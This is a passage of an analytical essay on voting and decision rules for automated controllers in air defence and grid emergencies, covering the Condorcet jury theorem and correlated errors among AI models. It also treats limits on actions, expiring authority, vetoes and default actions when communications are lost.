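A commander with several observers could let them vote between two possible answers. The eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet showed that if voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that a simple majority is the best rule for equally accurate, independent voters if both answers were equally likely to be correct before the vote.

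Hostile tracks are usually rare, and the two mistakes seldom do equal harm, so air defence needs a different rule. In Sah's analysis of committees, the right number of approvals is the smallest at which the action has a positive expected value. If three independent sensors are each right 95% of the time and 1 track in 50 is hostile, two hostile readings out of three again mean a 28% chance of an attacker. That is enough if L is ten times M, but if L and M are equal, all three readings must be hostile.

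The observers' independence matters more than their number. In the table below, each observer is right 80% of the time on average. The middle column adds a shared fault that occurs in one case in ten. Each observer is right only 35% of the time when the fault occurs and 85% of the time when it does not.

| Observers voting | Independent errors | Common fault in one case in ten | Copies of one reading |
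|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 94% | 90% | 80% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 90% | 80% |

With the common fault, 96 extra observers do not make the majority more reliable. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that as a group grows, the chance that its majority is wrong falls only as far as the chance that a shared cause makes each voter more likely to be wrong than right. If shared causes only add noise and each voter remains more likely to be right than wrong, the majority's chance of being right still approaches 100%, but more slowly.

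A common rule of thumb converts a group with shared errors into an equivalent number of independent voters. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives it as

effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

where N is the number of voters and ρ the correlation between any two of them. Fifteen observers with a correlation of 0.3 are worth about three independent ones, and no number of observers with that correlation is worth more than 3.3. The formula is only a rough guide, because, as *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) notes, groups with the same correlation between pairs can differ widely in accuracy.

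AI systems that check one another make many of the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer to 98.4%. On average, the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. Giving weak models an equal vote probably hurt too, but if errors had been independent, a vote among 15 reasonably good models would have corrected most of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. A control room that bought three leading models as a cross-check might therefore catch far fewer errors than it would if the models erred independently.

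The margin of a vote is also evidence of whether the majority is right. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) considers 14 independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% after an 8–6 split. A display that shows only the winning answer omits this information.

*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) describes an exception to the general rule that a unanimous vote is stronger evidence than a divided one. A unanimous yes can be weaker evidence if the voters' errors are more strongly linked when the right answer is no than when it is yes. A shared fault that makes every observer see an attacker would have this effect. Sailors on the Vincennes agreed that the airliner was descending, and their agreement may have been weak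 evidence for a similar reason.

### Limits on what the controller may do

The simplest way to limit a controller's final authority is to restrict the actions it can take by type, size, place or target. For example, TCAS can give only a narrow set of orders, and an AI agent could be capped in how much load it can cut. These limits don't need anyone's attention during the emergency.

Limits on what a controller may do cause harm when the right action lies outside them. A battery allowed to fire only at fast, low targets will let a slow drone through, and an enemy who learns the rule can send slow drones. Limits on the amount of an action are more dependable than limits on its target, because a device can measure megawatts or count missiles directly. A limit on targets depends on the controller's identification of the target, which may be wrong, as it was for the Patriot crew in Kuwait.

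### Expiry

Authority can also lapse after a set time unless a superior renews it. This protects against permission that lasts longer than the reason for it, such as a "weapons free" order still in force after a raid has ended. But renewals take up attention and communications, and a renewal can fail in the middle of an attack.

In a 12-hour raid where 1 renewal message in 20 is lost, a battery whose permission lasts one hour needs 11 renewals and has a 43% chance of losing its authority at least once. With four-hour permission, it needs two renewals and the chance is 10%. But unless someone withdraws it, the four-hour permission stays in force for an average of two hours after the raid, compared with 30 minutes for the one-hour permission. Commanders might reasonably choose the longer period over open sea and the shorter one near an airport. A warning some minutes before the permission lapses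 would have few drawbacks and would give the crew time to ask again.

### A right to stop but not to start

Command by negation, the arrangement for Gettysburg, guards against a mistaken shot without letting two people initiate shots independently. *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* and *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) both analyse how every extra check that blocks bad actions also blocks some good ones.

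The next table shows average losses per track, assuming two officers with independent evidence. Each approves 90% of needed shots and 20% of mistaken ones, and L is ten times M.

| Arrangement | Needed shots fired | Mistaken shots fired | Loss if 28% of tracks are hostile | Loss if 1% are hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One officer decides | 90% | 20% | 0.42M | 0.21M |
| A second officer can stop the shot | 81% | 4% | 0.56M | 0.06M |
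| Either officer can fire | 99% | 36% | 0.29M | 0.36M |

In a raid, when 28% of tracks are hostile, the veto does more harm than good. It prevents mistaken shots worth 0.12M per track, but wrong vetoes let through attackers that cost 0.25M. On a quiet day, when 1% are hostile, it prevents 0.16M of mistakes at a cost of about 0.01M. If the second officer sees only what the first sees, the veto loses most of its value in both cases. The veto also has to arrive in time, and Gettysburg's superiors were too late.

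A veto is a useful safeguard only when doing nothing is fairly safe. Doing nothing is dangerous on a failing grid, and someone with a veto over load shedding in Texas could have blacked out the state. Over Überlingen, a controller's order that contradicted the automatic collision-avoidance system contributed to the collision. Where both action and delay are dangerous, a veto that lapses after a few seconds unless its holder renews it does less harm, because a mistaken veto then only postpones the action. The calculation for a second reading roughly indicates how long that postponement can last.

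### A default for lost communications

Every bounded controller also needs a default action for when it loses contact with its superiors. As with the isolated missile batteries, holding fire lets some attackers through, and firing hits some harmless aircraft. Commanders can use the firing threshold to choose between the two. If L is ten times M, the crew should fire during a raid when there is a 28% chance that an aircraft is hostile, and hold fire near an open airport when the chance is 1%.

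The crew may also treat the silence as evidence of an attack. If an attack cuts the line half the time and ordinary faults cut it 5% of the time, silence multiplies the odds of an attack by ten. That would raise a 1% chance to just over 9%, barely past the threshold, without any new information about the track. But on a night when the network is overloaded, as it may have been near Tehran, the line could fail half the time without an attack, and silence would not change the odds. A crew cut off from headquarters has little means of telling an attack from an overload, so commanders should not let the default depend on how the crew interprets the silence.
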